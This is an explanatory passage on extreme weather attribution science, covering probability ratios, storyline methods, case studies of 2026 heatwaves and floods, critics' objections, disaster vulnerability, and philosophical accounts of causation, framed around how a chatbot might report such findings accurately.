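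Their advice on uncertainty applies to chatbots. They cite research in which a numerical range hardly reduced people's trust in a statement, while a verbal hedge reduced it significantly. They also found that most popular accounts dropped "at least" when reporting a lower bound. A chatbot passing on such a result should therefore give the range in numbers.

A pared-down heatwave study can take three or four days. The study of the January 2025 Los Angeles wildfires took about three weeks because it combined five kinds of evidence. For floods around Lake Kivu in central Africa, Barnes told Sabillo, five sets of rainfall data showed the rain falling in different places on different days, and the team gave up.

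### What the numbers mean

In an invented example, a heatwave at least as hot as the one that just happened has a p₁ = 1 in 100 chance of occurring in any given year in today's climate. Without human-caused warming, the chance would be p₀ = 1 in 400.

The **return period** is 1/p, the average time between such events if the climate stayed the same. Here it is 100 years now and 400 years without warming. A city that has just had a 100-year heatwave still has a 1 in 100 chance of another next year.

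The **probability ratio** compares the two chances:

PR = p₁/p₀ = 0.01/0.0025 = 4

The **fraction of attributable risk** is the share of today's chance that warming added:

FAR = 1 − p₀/p₁ = 1 − 0.0025/0.01 = 0.75

In 2016 the climate scientist Alexis Hannart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and colleagues connected these figures to the older distinction between necessary and sufficient causes. The **probability of necessary causation** is the chance that the event would not have happened without warming, given that it did happen. The **probability of sufficient causation** is the chance that adding warming would have produced the event in a year when it would otherwise not have happened.

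It helps to imagine 10,000 years, each played out once with warming and once without. There would be 100 heatwaves with warming and 25 without. Assume for now that warming never prevents a heatwave. Then the 25 are among the 100, and the years divide up like this:

| What happens in the year | Number of years |
|---|---|
| Heatwave with or without warming | 25 |
| Heatwave only with warming | 75 |
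| No heatwave either way | 9,900 |

Warming was necessary in 75 of the 100 years that had a heatwave, a probability of 0.75, which is the same as the fraction of attributable risk. It was sufficient in 75 of the 9,975 years that would have had no heatwave without it, a probability of about 0.0075. The second figure is low because warming can't cause a heatwave like this one without a stalled high-pressure system or something similar, and most years don't have the right weather. When the weather is right, warming usually determines whether the temperature crosses the threshold.

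The assumption that warming never prevents a heatwave may be wrong, since warming could shift some weather patterns elsewhere. If some of the 25 heatwaves disappeared in the warmer climate, then more than 75 of the 100 must have depended on warming, so the probability of necessity is at least 0.75. The probability of sufficiency would still be no more than about 0.01.

Both figures also depend on the period the question covers. If the question is why there was at least one such heatwave in a century, instead of why there was one this year, the same yearly chances lower the probability of necessity to about 0.65 and raise the probability of sufficiency to about 0.53. Warming therefore explains why a region keeps getting extreme heat much more fully than it explains why the region had extreme heat this July.

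### Why "four times as likely" doesn't mean "caused by"

In the invented example, one heatwave in four would have happened anyway, and the calculation doesn't show whether this was one of them. The 0.75 figure exceeds the Australian accident investigators' 66% standard, but a probability ratio describes every heatwave above the threshold, and the investigators don't accept that kind of general rate on its own.

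Other causes can also offset some of climate change's effect. In January 2026, south-eastern Australia had its worst heatwave in six years. World Weather Attribution's *Climate change eclipses La Niña cooling in Australia to drive extreme heatwave* (2026) reports that climate change made such heat about five times as likely, so that it now comes about once every 5 years instead of once every 25. A weak La Niña, a natural cooling of the tropical Pacific, made such heat 20% to 45% less likely. The statement "Climate change caused the heatwave" leaves out La Niña and the weather that brought the heat that week.

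Phillips (2026), in *Big Temps, Big Storms, and Climate Change*, advises people to ask whether climate change made an event more likely or more severe, since attribution science doesn't test whether it was the only cause. If a user asks whether climate change "caused" a heatwave, a chatbot doesn't have to refuse. It can answer whether climate change made the heatwave more likely or more severe, and briefly explain why it is answering that question.

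The fraction of attributable risk is even easier to misuse, because it looks like a share of the damage when it is a share of the chance of exceeding a threshold. Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, did about $90 billion of damage. One group of researchers estimated the fraction for its rainfall at about three-quarters, multiplied the damage by it, and attributed $67 billion to climate change. This method assumes that a slightly weaker storm, below the threshold, would have done no damage, when it would still have flooded thousands of homes. Some of the same researchers later warned against using the fraction this way.

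### A heatwave over the Fourth of July

In the summer of 2026, a high-pressure system stalled over the central and eastern United States just before the country's 250th birthday. World Weather Attribution's *Fossil fuels are heating America's 250th birthday* (2026) came out before the heat was over and relied partly on forecasts. The group looked at the hottest five days over a large region of the US and Canada. It measured daytime and nighttime temperatures, and also wet bulb globe temperature, an index that combines heat with humidity. The comparison is with a climate 1.4°C cooler:

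| Measure | Probability ratio (range) | Change in intensity (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Humid heat | infinite (4,970 to infinite) | 1.50°C (0.27 to 2.16) |
| Humid heat, fitted without 2026 | infinite (4.9 to infinite) | 0.79°C (0.09 to 1.55) |
| Nighttime temperature | 11 (1.2 to infinite) | 1.05°C (0.11 to 2.00) |
| Daytime temperature | 4.7 (0.9 to 1,650) | 0.92°C (−0.08 to 1.82) |

The fitted curve can produce an infinite ratio. For heat, ξ is usually negative, which gives the curve an upper limit at μ − σ/ξ. The humid heat of July 2026 was above the limit for the cooler climate, so p₀ was zero and the ratio was infinite. This result depends on the curve being right at its edge, where there are hardly any data. Otto and colleagues write that exact figures this close to infinity are meaningless, and that scientists should just say the event is too rare to quantify in the cooler climate.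 The study of the July heat does so in one place, calling it "virtually impossible" without warming, but elsewhere it states flatly that the event would not have happened.

The second row shows how much such numbers can depend on a single year. When the statisticians left out 2026 itself, as the group that wrote the protocol had done in earlier studies, the lower bound dropped about a thousandfold, from 4,970 to 4.9. The estimated effect on intensity fell by about half, which is a large revision but a much smaller one.

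For daytime temperature, the best estimate is that such heat has become a little over four times as likely, close to the figure in the invented example. The range runs from slightly less likely to 1,650 times as likely, so these data alone can't rule out no change. A second dataset, which starts in 1980, shows a slight decline in the region's hottest daytime temperatures. The evidence that climate change made the heat worse is therefore strong for humid heat but much weaker for daytime temperature.

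The study also shows the drawbacks of working fast. Its tables use observation-based data without the climate models that the full protocol requires, so they can't separate warming from other influences as clearly. One probability ratio in the table for the second dataset has a negative lower bound, which is impossible. The three figures there match those given for the change in humid heat, so someone seems to have pasted them into the wrong cell. These problems don't overturn the finding that warming made the humid heat worse, which fits a large body of earlier research. But a chatbot that quoted "4,970 times" as a measurement would mislead people.

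### Large changes in likelihood, small changes in intensity

Climate change can make a heatwave a hundred times as likely without causing most of its heat, although people who hear that figure often assume it did. The figure measures how much rarer the same temperature would have been in a cooler climate. To find how much heat climate change added, researchers estimate how hot an equally rare event would have been in that cooler climate.

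Suppose, again with invented figures, that the temperature of the year's hottest spell follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2°C, and that warming has moved the curve up by 1°C. A spell that now comes once in 100 years would have come about once in 420 without that warming, so warming has made it roughly four times as likely but only 1°C hotter. The same shift makes a 1-in-10-year spell about 2.7 times as likely and a 1-in-1,000-year spell about 6 times as likely. The effect is larger for rarer spells because the curve gets steeper, relative to its height, toward its edge.

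World Weather Attribution's *Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves* (2026) compares Europe's June 2026 heatwave with the climate of 2003. The daytime heat had become about 10 times as likely since then, and the nighttime heat more than 100 times as likely. A similar heatwave in June 2003 would have been about 2°C cooler by day and 1.3°C cooler at night. The likelihood rose more at night even though the temperature rose less, probably because June nights vary less from year to year.

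An honest answer gives both numbers. Alone, "a hundred times as likely" suggests that the night would have been pleasant without warming, and "1.3°C hotter" can sound trivial. That extra heat matters to someone already near the limit of what their body can stand, but neither number measures how many deaths it caused.

### Taking the weather pattern as given

WWA's main method treats a heatwave as one of a class of similar events, while the storyline approach starts with the individual event. Researchers identify the conditions that produced it, such as the pressure pattern, dry soil and sea temperature, and then simulate the same sequence in today's climate and in a cooler one. Because it explains a particular event, the approach is the closest thing in climate science to an accident investigation. Ted Shepherd, one of its earliest advocates, calls it "forensic".

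A storyline study holds the weather pattern fixed, so it does not measure whether warming has made that pattern more or less common. If stalled high-pressure systems became half as frequent and each one a degree hotter, a storyline study would detect the extra degree but not the decline in frequency. Critics therefore say the approach can produce false positives. Its supporters reply that the probabilistic approach produces false negatives, because climate models simulate winds and pressure systems badly and the noise can hide a real effect.

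The conditions that produced a record were close to ideal for producing it, so in a tightly constrained simulation almost any change, including a cooler climate, can make the record less likely. Philip and colleagues therefore recommend simulating a warmer climate too. If the event becomes less likely in both the cooler and the warmer climate, part of the apparent effect of warming comes from how the simulation was set up.

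Researchers have used both approaches on the heatwave that struck the Pacific Northwest in June 2021 and broke some local records by more than 6°C. WWA's rapid study found that climate change had made it at least 150 times as likely. Nicholas Leach, a climate scientist at Oxford, and his colleagues later used a weather forecast model, starting some simulations only three days before the peak so that they closely matched the real event. They found that climate change had made the heatwave eight times as likely. The estimates of how much hotter climate change made it are much closer together, at 1.3°C from Leach's team and up to 2°C in the research that Phillips cites.

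Some rapid studies now do a version of this alongside the statistics. For the Fourth of July heat, WWA compared past days with a similar pressure pattern and found that the pattern had changed little, but temperatures under it were about 1–3°C higher across much of North America than in 1950–1979. PreventionWeb's *Heatwave over eastern North America in the late June-early July 2026* (2026) reports a separate study, which found that similar conditions are now up to about 2.5°C warmer. When methods this different agree on an effect of a degree or two, a chatbot can report that effect with more confidence than it can report any single probability ratio.

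### Answering before there is a study

There may be no study of a heatwave on its first day, and most events are never studied. Phillips points out that an unstudied event can still be connected to warming, because long-term research has already established how warming affects many kinds of weather. A chatbot could say right away that warming has made heatwaves in the region hotter and more likely, but that nobody has yet estimated by how much for this one. That causal claim has good evidence behind it, and a chatbot that waited for a study would withhold something scientists already know.

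The approach is much harder to extend to human decisions. A rapid estimate of whether staffing cuts worsened the Texas flood would need a defined class of events, many past cases and a way to estimate what would have happened with a full staff. Nobody had any of this ready in July 2025, so a figure such as "a 30% chance that the cuts contributed" would have been a guess. Researchers could prepare some of it before the next flood. The weather service already averages its warning times over many floods, and researchers could compare offices with many vacancies to offices with few, and publish the method in advance. They would have to account for some offices covering much more flood-prone country than others.

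## Which weather disasters attribution science can speak for

How much anyone can say about climate change's role in the first days after a disaster depends mostly on the kind of weather. Scientists can link most heatwaves to warming, but they can't yet link a tornado to it. The most thorough guide to the cases in between is a July 2026 report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the federal government. A committee of 14 experts spent 18 months on the report, which updates a first review from 2016.

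### From heatwaves to tornadoes

The National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) expresses the most confidence about extreme heat and cold, followed by heavy rain over large areas, and the least about thunderstorms and tornadoes. VX News' *National Academies of Science, Engineering, and Medicine Attributes Extreme Weather* describes a chart in the report that rates nine types of event on how well scientists understand climate change's effect on them in general and how confidently scientists can attribute a specific case. Every type scores lower on the second rating. A chatbot can therefore explain how warming affects hurricanes in general with more confidence than how it affected a particular hurricane.

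The last column below is a suggestion based on the ranking, not the committee's wording:

| Event | Confidence for a specific case | What a chatbot could say before any study |
|---|---|---|
| Heatwave | Highest | Warming made it hotter and more likely |
| Cold spell | High | Warming has made cold like this rarer |
| Heavy rain over a large area | High | Warming probably added rain, by an unknown amount |
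| Drought | Middle | Heat probably dried the soil faster, but the lack of rain may be natural |
| Hurricane | Middle | Warming probably made it wetter, but may not have made it more likely |
| Wildfire | Middle | Hot, dry fire weather is more common, but that doesn't explain how this fire started |
| Snow or ice storm, winter windstorm | Lower | The effect on this storm is unclear |
| Thunderstorm, tornado, hail | Lowest | Nobody can yet say either way |

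The chart has no category for floods that start with a rock or ice avalanche, and a chatbot could easily mistake one of these for a flood caused by rain.

Accounts of the report differ on hurricanes. *How do scientists know if climate change made a heat wave*, by Smiley, Singh and two other committee members, describes confidence about climate change's contribution as relatively high. Eos' *We’re Getting Better at Knowing When Climate Change Is to Blame* reports that confidence in attributing specific hurricanes is still low. The writers were probably considering different questions. Studies using several methods agree that warming increased Hurricane Harvey's rainfall, by roughly 20% to 38%, but it is much harder to tell whether warming made a storm like Harvey more likely to form and then stall over Houston. The committee's chair, James Hurrell, made a similar distinction for fires. In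 Inside Climate News' *As Climate Extremes Collide, Attribution Science Evolves*, he says confidence is high for dangerous fire weather, while the committee still considers individual fires hard to attribute.

Physics explains much of the ranking. Warming directly affects temperature and how much moisture the air holds. Its effect on winds and storm tracks is less direct, and scientists understand it less well. Global climate models can also only approximate thunderstorms, which are usually smaller than one grid square. Temperature records are also more complete than storm records. Many weather stations have measured temperature for a century or more, but a tornado or hailstorm may go unrecorded if nobody sees it.

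Poor records and models also lower confidence in much of the Global South, even for kinds of weather that scientists can attribute elsewhere. A chatbot that considered only the type of event would be overconfident about heavy rain in Ghana.

Some scientists think the committee was too cautious. The climate scientist Michael Mann, in *Comments on National Academy of Sciences Report on Climate Change* (2026), argues that climate models miss a process that makes the summer jet stream get stuck, and so underestimate long spells of heat. His team found that such episodes had tripled in half a century. The committee wrote that these changes "have not yet been definitively linked to anthropogenic warming". Mann is defending his own research, but even if he is right that the published estimates for some heatwaves are too low, a chatbot's first-day answer about a heatwave would hardly change.

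Researchers can be confident about how warming changed the weather without being confident about how much harm it added. To estimate how many deaths or flooded homes warming added, they also need to know who was exposed and how well their buildings held up, and the committee considers this work to be at an early stage. Harm can also grow faster than rainfall. Smiley and colleagues cite studies in which warming increased the number of properties Harvey flooded by a larger percentage than it increased the storm's rainfall.

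### Assam, where scientists found no clear effect

Assam, in northeastern India, floods nearly every monsoon. In 2026 floods and landslides affected more than 500,000 people across the region and killed at least 99 in Assam alone. In *Flood impacts in Assam driven by high exposure and structural vulnerability* (2026), World Weather Attribution analyzed heavy rain over three days and over 30 days in part of Upper Assam. It found that rain this heavy now falls there more often than once every two years. The best estimates from the records show no trend, but the area has so few weather stations that the scientists couldn't rule out an increase or a decrease. In the climate models, 1.4°C of warming made no material difference, though the models reproduce the area's rainfall poorly.

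The scientists traced the harm mainly to the land and how people use it. The Brahmaputra carries sediment down from the Himalayas, which raises the riverbed and leaves less room for water. Unplanned building, deforestation and bad drainage add to the danger. During the colonial period, plantations took over land and forced many indigenous communities onto flood-prone riverbanks. The embankments the state relies on can trap silt, block drainage and give way.

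A review of 35 studies suggests that human changes of this kind now explain how often floods happen better than natural variation in rainfall does. This is good evidence about flooding in Assam generally. But the review doesn't estimate how much lower the water would have been in 2026 if the wetlands had survived, so it isn't enough to show that deforestation caused this flood.

News coverage made the climate finding sound firmer than it was. One of the scientists, Mariam Zachariah, told reporters that they had found "no detectable climate change signal". Mongabay's *Infrastructure and land use behind devastating India monsoon floods* (2026) reported that the research pointed to structural failures "rather than climate change". But failing to detect an effect in sparse data doesn't show that there was none. Warmer air holds more moisture, so 1.4°C of warming would add about 10% to heavy rain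 in Assam unless something offset it, such as a change in the winds. A careful chatbot would say that scientists looked for an effect and didn't find one, but that their data were poor.

It is also unclear how well the study covers the rain that did the most damage. According to Mongabay, the three-day analysis covered June 26–29 and the 30-day analysis covered June 20 to July 19. The worst flooding followed heavy rain on July 18–21. EastMojo's *How torrential rain in Nagaland devastated Upper Assam* (2026) reports that an official assessment blamed rain in the hills upstream on July 18–20. Nagaland, the neighboring state, received 85 mm in those three days against a normal 30.3 mm, and one of its districts received almost six times its normal amount. Most of the deaths seem to have come after this rain. Climate Fact Checks' *The Flood That Was Forecast* cites a July 22 newspaper headline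 that put the toll at 31, including 21 deaths in one day.

Both findings could be right. "Normal" here means the average for those dates, and the wettest three days of any year are far above average, so rain can be several times normal and still come every couple of years. The assessment also suited Assam's government, which had been saying that the flood came from upstream. Until somebody estimates how rare the July rain was in the Nagaland hills, a chatbot shouldn't call it unexceptional.

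### West Africa, where models and observations disagreed

In June 2026 heavy rain flooded cities along the Gulf of Guinea, from Côte d'Ivoire to Nigeria. Kimutai, Keeping and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Change and urban pressures intensify flood risk*, a World Weather Attribution report, studied the three days from June 20 to 22. They tested 70 climate models and kept the 28 that reproduced the region's rainy season and rainfall patterns well enough. Then they compared the models with four sets of observation-based data:

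| Evidence | Times as likely (95% range) | Change in rainfall (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 5.4 (0.4 to 8,470) | +23% (−13% to +69%) |
| Climate models | 1.2 (0.6 to 2.6) | +3.5% (−8% to +16%) |
| Average weighted by precision | 1.2 (0.6 to 4.4) | +5.5% (−10% to +23%) |
| Simple average | 2.5 (0.4 to 472) | +13% (−13% to +44%) |

Rain like this now falls about once every three years. Without warming, it would have fallen about once every 16 years based on the observations, or once every three and a half years based on the models. Every range in the table includes the possibility of no change.

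World Weather Attribution normally prefers the weighted average, which here is close to the models' results because their range is narrower. This time the scientists decided that no combined figure was meaningful, because the models showed a much smaller increase than the records did. In Carbon Brief's *Cited 21 July 2026* (2026), lead author Joyce Kimutai explains that many of the people who develop climate models work in the global north and lack expertise in tropical weather.

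She may well be right about the models, which show less than half of the 10% increase that the extra moisture would suggest. But the observations show more than double that increase, and they come from short, noisy records. Warming probably added to the rain. The main reason to think so is the physics, and the study provides little evidence of how much rain warming added.

Public summaries left out much of this uncertainty. Kimutai and colleagues wrote that their ranges "are very large and encompass no change". World Weather Attribution's press release, *Climate change supercharged rainfall that caused deadly West Africa flooding* (2026), gave an increase of "between 4 and 23%", as if the two best estimates were the ends of a range. UN Ghana (2026) then wrote that the models showed "at least a 4% increase" and the records "up to 23%", which presented the best estimates as limits. A chatbot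 searching the web might easily find one of these summaries first, so it should check the scientific report before giving a number.

The press release also left unclear which rain had killed people. It said that the flash floods it linked to the rain of June 20–22 had killed 59 people in Côte d'Ivoire. The scientific report starts that count in mid-May, and it dates a 172 mm downpour in Abidjan, the country's largest city, to June 29.

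Scientists had run into the same problem after two cyclones struck Sri Lanka and Southeast Asia in November 2025. Down To Earth's *Extreme rainfall from cyclones Senyar and Ditwah made more intense by warming* reports that the models didn't match the observed trends, so the scientists gave no figure for the effect of climate change. The West African press release would have been better without such a figure too.

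### The critics, and how well the replies hold up

World Weather Attribution usually finds that climate change made the events it studies worse, and its critics take this as a sign of bias. The Heartland Institute's *Attribution Studies Are Built on Flawed Logic, Poor Assumptions* (2026) cites a count of 24 such findings from 29 events in 2025. Heartland is a think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, as does the Global Warming Policy Foundation, the source of the count. The count is hard to interpret because a group that studies many heatwaves should usually find an effect.

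The selection is uneven in other ways. Otto, Barnes and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The added value of yet another attribution study* that researchers keep returning to heatwaves while largely neglecting small island states. The research group Climate Central maps automated estimates of how warming has changed the odds of each day's temperatures, including cold ones, according to Claims Journal's *Scientists Affirm Climate Change Fuels Extreme Weather* (2026). This already avoids the selection problem for temperature, because nobody has to pick the event, but floods would be much harder to automate.

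Some people also suspect that scientists can get the answer they want by adjusting the dates or the area. Otto and colleagues, most of whom work with World Weather Attribution, reply that the choice of dataset often matters more than the definition of the event, particularly for temperature. The West African results fit this, since the estimated increase in rainfall ranged from 4% to 36% across datasets under the same definition, though the lowest figure came from a preliminary dataset that the scientists used only up to 2025. But the reply is about the size of the estimate, so it doesn't address the problem in Assam, where the three-day analysis covered the wrong days for the worst of the flooding.

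Rapid studies usually come out before peer review, as critics rightly point out. The West African report names three reviewers, but all of them work at organizations that belong to the collaboration. An outside reviewer might have noticed that the text gives an increase of about 36% for one dataset while the table beside it gives 28%. The National Academies' committee recommends periodic peer review for groups that produce routine rapid studies. This would improve the method without delaying each study by months.

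A better test would be to compare many rapid findings with later peer-reviewed ones, but nobody seems to have done this systematically. The early estimates for Hurricane Florence and the Pacific Northwest heatwave both changed in later work, but a few famous events aren't enough to estimate an error rate.

The scientists who studied the disasters in Assam and West Africa started by looking for a trend, and in Assam they didn't find a clear one. A method that assumed climate change was to blame couldn't have produced that result. The Heartland Institute is therefore wrong to say that attribution studies assume this and then claim to have proved it, and that they don't look at trends.

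The narrower charge that researchers set models aside only when the models show too small an effect is harder to dismiss. If they do this, model results can never count as evidence against a role for climate change. In West Africa the models showed very little effect, and the scientists concluded that the models were underestimating it, even though all 28 had passed their screening. In Assam the models also showed a weak effect, but the scientists treated them as agreeing with the records. They had a reason to treat the cases differently, since the best estimate from the records was a large increase in West Africa and no trend in Assam. But they made that judgment after seeing the results, and a rule published in advance would be more convincing.

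Other critics reject the idea of attributing any single event. In the Washington Examiner's *The National Academy of Sciences endorses the impossible* (2026), Benjamin Zycher of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, quotes the Academies' own 2016 statement that attribution "in a deterministic manner is generally not possible". That is still true, and it's a good objection to a chatbot saying climate change "caused" a flood, but a weaker one to scientists estimating how much warming changed the odds or the rainfall.

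The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that attribution studies of heavy rain, drought and storms can go beyond what scientists know about trends in those events. It says the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) finds clear trends in extreme heat but mixed evidence for the other three. This understates the evidence on rain, because the IPCC has high confidence that heavy rain has increased over most land areas with enough data. Cato's warning is fair for places without enough data, such as Assam and the Gulf of Guinea. On heatwaves, Cato and the National Academies agree that humans have influenced the trend.

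The most serious technical problem is that two reasonable methods can give opposite answers. Ermis, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-method extreme event attribution*, applied three versions of the storyline approach and one probabilistic method to Storm Babet, which hit Britain and northern Europe in October 2023. The methods differed in how well they reproduced the weather pattern that occurred. The researchers concluded that when the climate signal is uncertain, such differences can even reverse the result, so that warming appears to make a storm worse under one method and milder under another.

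Babet is a type of storm near the bottom of the National Academies' ranking, while Harvey's rainfall, on which the methods broadly agree, is closer to the top. So disagreement between methods is probably worst for the types of event that scientists are already cautious about. The committee wants more studies that apply several methods to the same event. Happé, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Extreme Event Monitoring and Attribution Service*, plan to do this for a heatwave, a drought, fire weather and extreme rain. In the meantime, a chatbot with only one study of a winter storm should say that another method might reverse the result.

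## The case for naming the decisions and people behind a disaster

When people die in one valley during a storm and survive in the next, the difference depends on where they lived, how sturdy their houses were and whether anyone warned them. Even a precise estimate of how much rain warming added to the storm wouldn't explain that difference. People made decisions about housing and warnings beforehand, often in public. The argument for naming those decisions is that somebody could have made them differently, and still can before the next storm.

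### Why disasters aren't natural

Researchers divide the risk of a disaster into the **hazard**, which is the physical event, and the **exposure** and **vulnerability** of the people and property in its way. A flood in an empty valley is a hazard but not a disaster, because no people or property are exposed to it.

In 1756, the year after an earthquake destroyed Lisbon, Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote to Voltaire that the city's crowding had added to the death toll. The modern version of this argument dates from 1976, when Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner published "Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters" in *Nature*. They argued that disasters had become more common over half a century without any change in geology or climate large enough to explain it, so people must have become more vulnerable. Better reporting probably accounts for part of that rise, but their main point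 doesn't depend on the trend. PreventionWeb's *Why "natural" disasters aren't all that natural* complains that 40 years later, politicians and the media were still blaming freak natural events for failures of development.

Two earthquakes in 2010 show how much exposure and vulnerability can matter. Haiti's had a magnitude of 7.0 and killed more than 100,000 people. Chile's had a magnitude of 8.8, releasing about 500 times as much energy, and killed about 500 people. Chile had enforced strict building codes for decades. Haiti's earthquake also struck close to the capital, while Chile's was offshore, but few engineers would attribute the whole difference in deaths to distance.

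Much of the evidence about the decisions behind a disaster exists before it happens, in zoning maps, budgets and inspection reports, so officials can use it while they are still deciding what to rebuild and where.

Leaving out human decisions isn't neutral either, because a natural explanation usually takes their place. In August 2025 a torrent of water and debris swept away homes in Dharali, a village in the Indian Himalayas. Nine days later another flood killed at least 65 people in Kishtwar district. Some officials and reporters blamed cloudbursts, which India's weather service defines as at least 100 mm of rain in an hour over 20 to 30 square kilometers. Eco-Business' *Are cloudbursts a scapegoat for India’s floods?* reports that neither place had recorded that much rain. Experts warned that blaming cloudbursts hides the effects of deforestation, road-cutting and unregulated construction.

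The same experts said they didn't yet know what had caused the floods, and the nearest automatic weather station to Dharali was 7 km away. A chatbot could therefore have said that nobody had shown there was a cloudburst, but it couldn't have justified blaming construction instead, because another natural hazard could have caused the floods. That happened in the same region in 2021, when officials and reporters blamed the Chamoli disaster on a cloudburst or a bursting glacial lake, and scientists traced it a month later to an avalanche of rock and ice.

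### A quick way to look for human factors

World Weather Attribution has a method for assessing exposure and vulnerability within weeks. *A protocol for vulnerability and exposure assessment in rapid extreme event attribution* (Singh, Arrighi and colleagues, preprint, January 2026) explains that the group wants to get people past the yes-or-no question of whether climate change was to blame.

The team first scans news articles, government websites and disaster summaries to learn who suffered and where. It also recruits local experts, ideally two to eight, though some studies have had none and one had more than 30. Together they choose themes to research, using a template for the type of hazard. The flood template includes questions about land use, health, household finances, critical services, early warnings and insurance. Each expert reviews the academic literature and the reports of governments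 and aid agencies on one theme. The group then compares drafts and looks for gaps. Reviewers, including at least one colleague who didn't help write the text, check the result. Separately, the team estimates how many people the hazard reached by laying a population map over the affected area.

In southern Madagascar, where many people went hungry during a drought from 2019 to 2021, the group found that climate change had not significantly raised the likelihood of the drought. It pointed out instead that about 90% of the population lived below the poverty line, bad roads had pushed up food prices, locusts had invaded, and the COVID-19 pandemic had wiped out casual jobs in the cities. Local experts identified the pandemic's effect before it appeared in the academic literature. In a 2025 heatwave in Norway, Sweden and Finland, the contributing factors the group listed included cuts in the capacity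 of health and social services over the summer holidays.

Some of these findings are easier to trace to a decision than others, because someone decides how many nurses work in July, but no single official is responsible for a 90% poverty rate.

Singh and colleagues call the method a "first look" and acknowledge its weaknesses. News coverage focuses on what went wrong, so it tends to miss whatever reduced the harm. It also favors places near large media organizations. After floods in eastern Mexico in 2025, the news scan found mostly urban damage, while local experts put equal emphasis on rural indigenous communities. Researchers may favor factors that have good data or a heading in the template. Official reviews usually arrive too late to use, and there is no time for household surveys. The templates are also biased because their 2025 update relied mainly on the first 20 English-language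 papers that Google Scholar returned for each hazard.

The method's biggest limitation for naming the decisions or people responsible is that it doesn't test a counterfactual. The team identifies factors that "probably shaped" the harm, but doesn't estimate how many people would have lived if the roads or the drains had been better. There is no agreed alternative, and COMPASS's *Guidance note on qualitatively assessing vulnerability factors in attribution studies* (2025) stresses that no single method works everywhere. Based on a study of this kind, a chatbot could say that unplanned building probably contributed to a flood. It couldn't say that the building caused the deaths, and it would have even less basis for saying that the mayor caused them.

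### Why people pick out one cause

Any disaster has many causes, but people usually mention only one or two. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to work out how people choose. *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton, 1992) explains that Hart and Honoré begin with everything the harm depended on. When an arsonist burns down a house, the fire depends on both the match and the oxygen in the air, but people call only the match the cause. Hart and Honoré argue that people pick out voluntary human acts and abnormal conditions as causes, and treat whatever is normal as background.

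What counts as normal depends on who is asking. In their example, an Indian peasant blames a famine on drought, because the government's food policy is a normal part of his life. An international food agency blames the government's failure to build up reserves, because that failure sets India apart from other countries. The two could agree on every fact and still name different causes. A chatbot that names "the cause" of a famine therefore relies on one view of what is normal, probably without telling the user.

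Hart and Honoré also asked when a later event relieves an earlier actor of responsibility. If one person drops a cigarette in dry bracken and another deliberately pours gasoline on the dying flames, the second person caused the forest fire. But someone who lights a fire knowing that a hurricane is forecast can't blame the hurricane for spreading it. By the same reasoning, the common defense that a storm was to blame for a disaster is much weaker if official maps already showed that the land would flood.

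Lipton thinks Hart and Honoré rely too much on abnormality, since the drought and the missing reserves would both help explain the famine even if both were routine. He puts more weight on whether a factor made the harm more likely. Suppose a driver speeds for a while, slows down, and then collides with a truck at an intersection. If he had never sped, he would have reached the intersection at a different moment and missed the truck. The speeding was wrong, and the crash depended on it, but it didn't cause the crash because it didn't make a crash more likely. A search for misconduct before a disaster will find many wrongs that likewise didn't make the disaster more likely.

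Experiments show how easily people connect wrongdoing with causation. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser told participants about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both do. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that one of the two had caused the problem. The average was 5.2 among those asked about the professor and 2.8 among those asked about the assistant, although the problem depended equally on both.

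In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) defend this way of thinking by arguing that people call something a cause when it would be a good thing to change, and that making the professor follow the rule is a better fix than making the assistant go without. If they are right, naming the decision that broke a rule is a practical way to explain a disaster, because people then know what to fix.

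Other researchers think people are biased, and that they first decide whom to blame and then adjust their view of the cause. In some experiments, people gave the rule-breaker a larger causal role even when the rule had nothing to do with the outcome, which is hard to defend as good targeting. But blame can't be the whole explanation, because Hitchcock and Knobe found the same pattern when people judged a machine and called the part that was out of place the cause.

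Many readers who see "the county's decision caused the deaths" will take it to mean that the county did wrong. If a chatbot called the decision a cause only because it looked wrong, those readers will count the same evidence of wrongdoing twice. It is safer for the chatbot to ask whether the decision made a difference before asking whether it was wrong.

### When doing nothing counts as a cause

Many of the decisions people blame after a disaster are omissions, such as not installing a siren or not carrying out an inspection. Suppose a dam bursts after the state inspector never went to see it, and a proper inspection would have saved it. A dentist in the next town could also have saved it by hiring an engineer to inspect it, but people name the inspector because inspecting dams was his job.

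An omission therefore counts as a cause only if someone had a duty to act, or was at least expected to. So "the failure to inspect caused the burst" is partly a moral or legal claim, even though it sounds purely factual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005) adds that an omission can make someone legally responsible for a harm even when people would ordinarily say that the person failed to prevent it, not that they caused it. Before naming an omission as a cause, a chatbot should be able to identify the law, contract or established practice that made the missing action somebody's job.

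The usual test for a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it. This test can clear both parties when two fail at once. Suppose a weather office sends no alert, and the county has nobody on duty to pass one on. Each can say that doing its own job would have changed nothing, because the other's failure would still have kept the alert from reaching anyone. Some legal theorists, including Hart and Honoré, prefer to ask whether each failure was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Both failures meet that test. A chatbot that applied the usual test to each failure separately could name nobody when it should name both.

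### The trouble with hindsight

People who know how an event turned out tend to think they would have predicted it. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some weren't told the outcome. The others were told, usually falsely, that a particular one of four possible outcomes had occurred. All then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

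In one group, students who weren't told the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while students told that the British had won gave it 57%. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome a 38% chance, compared with 21% among students who weren't told the ending. Across several events and groups, hearing an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

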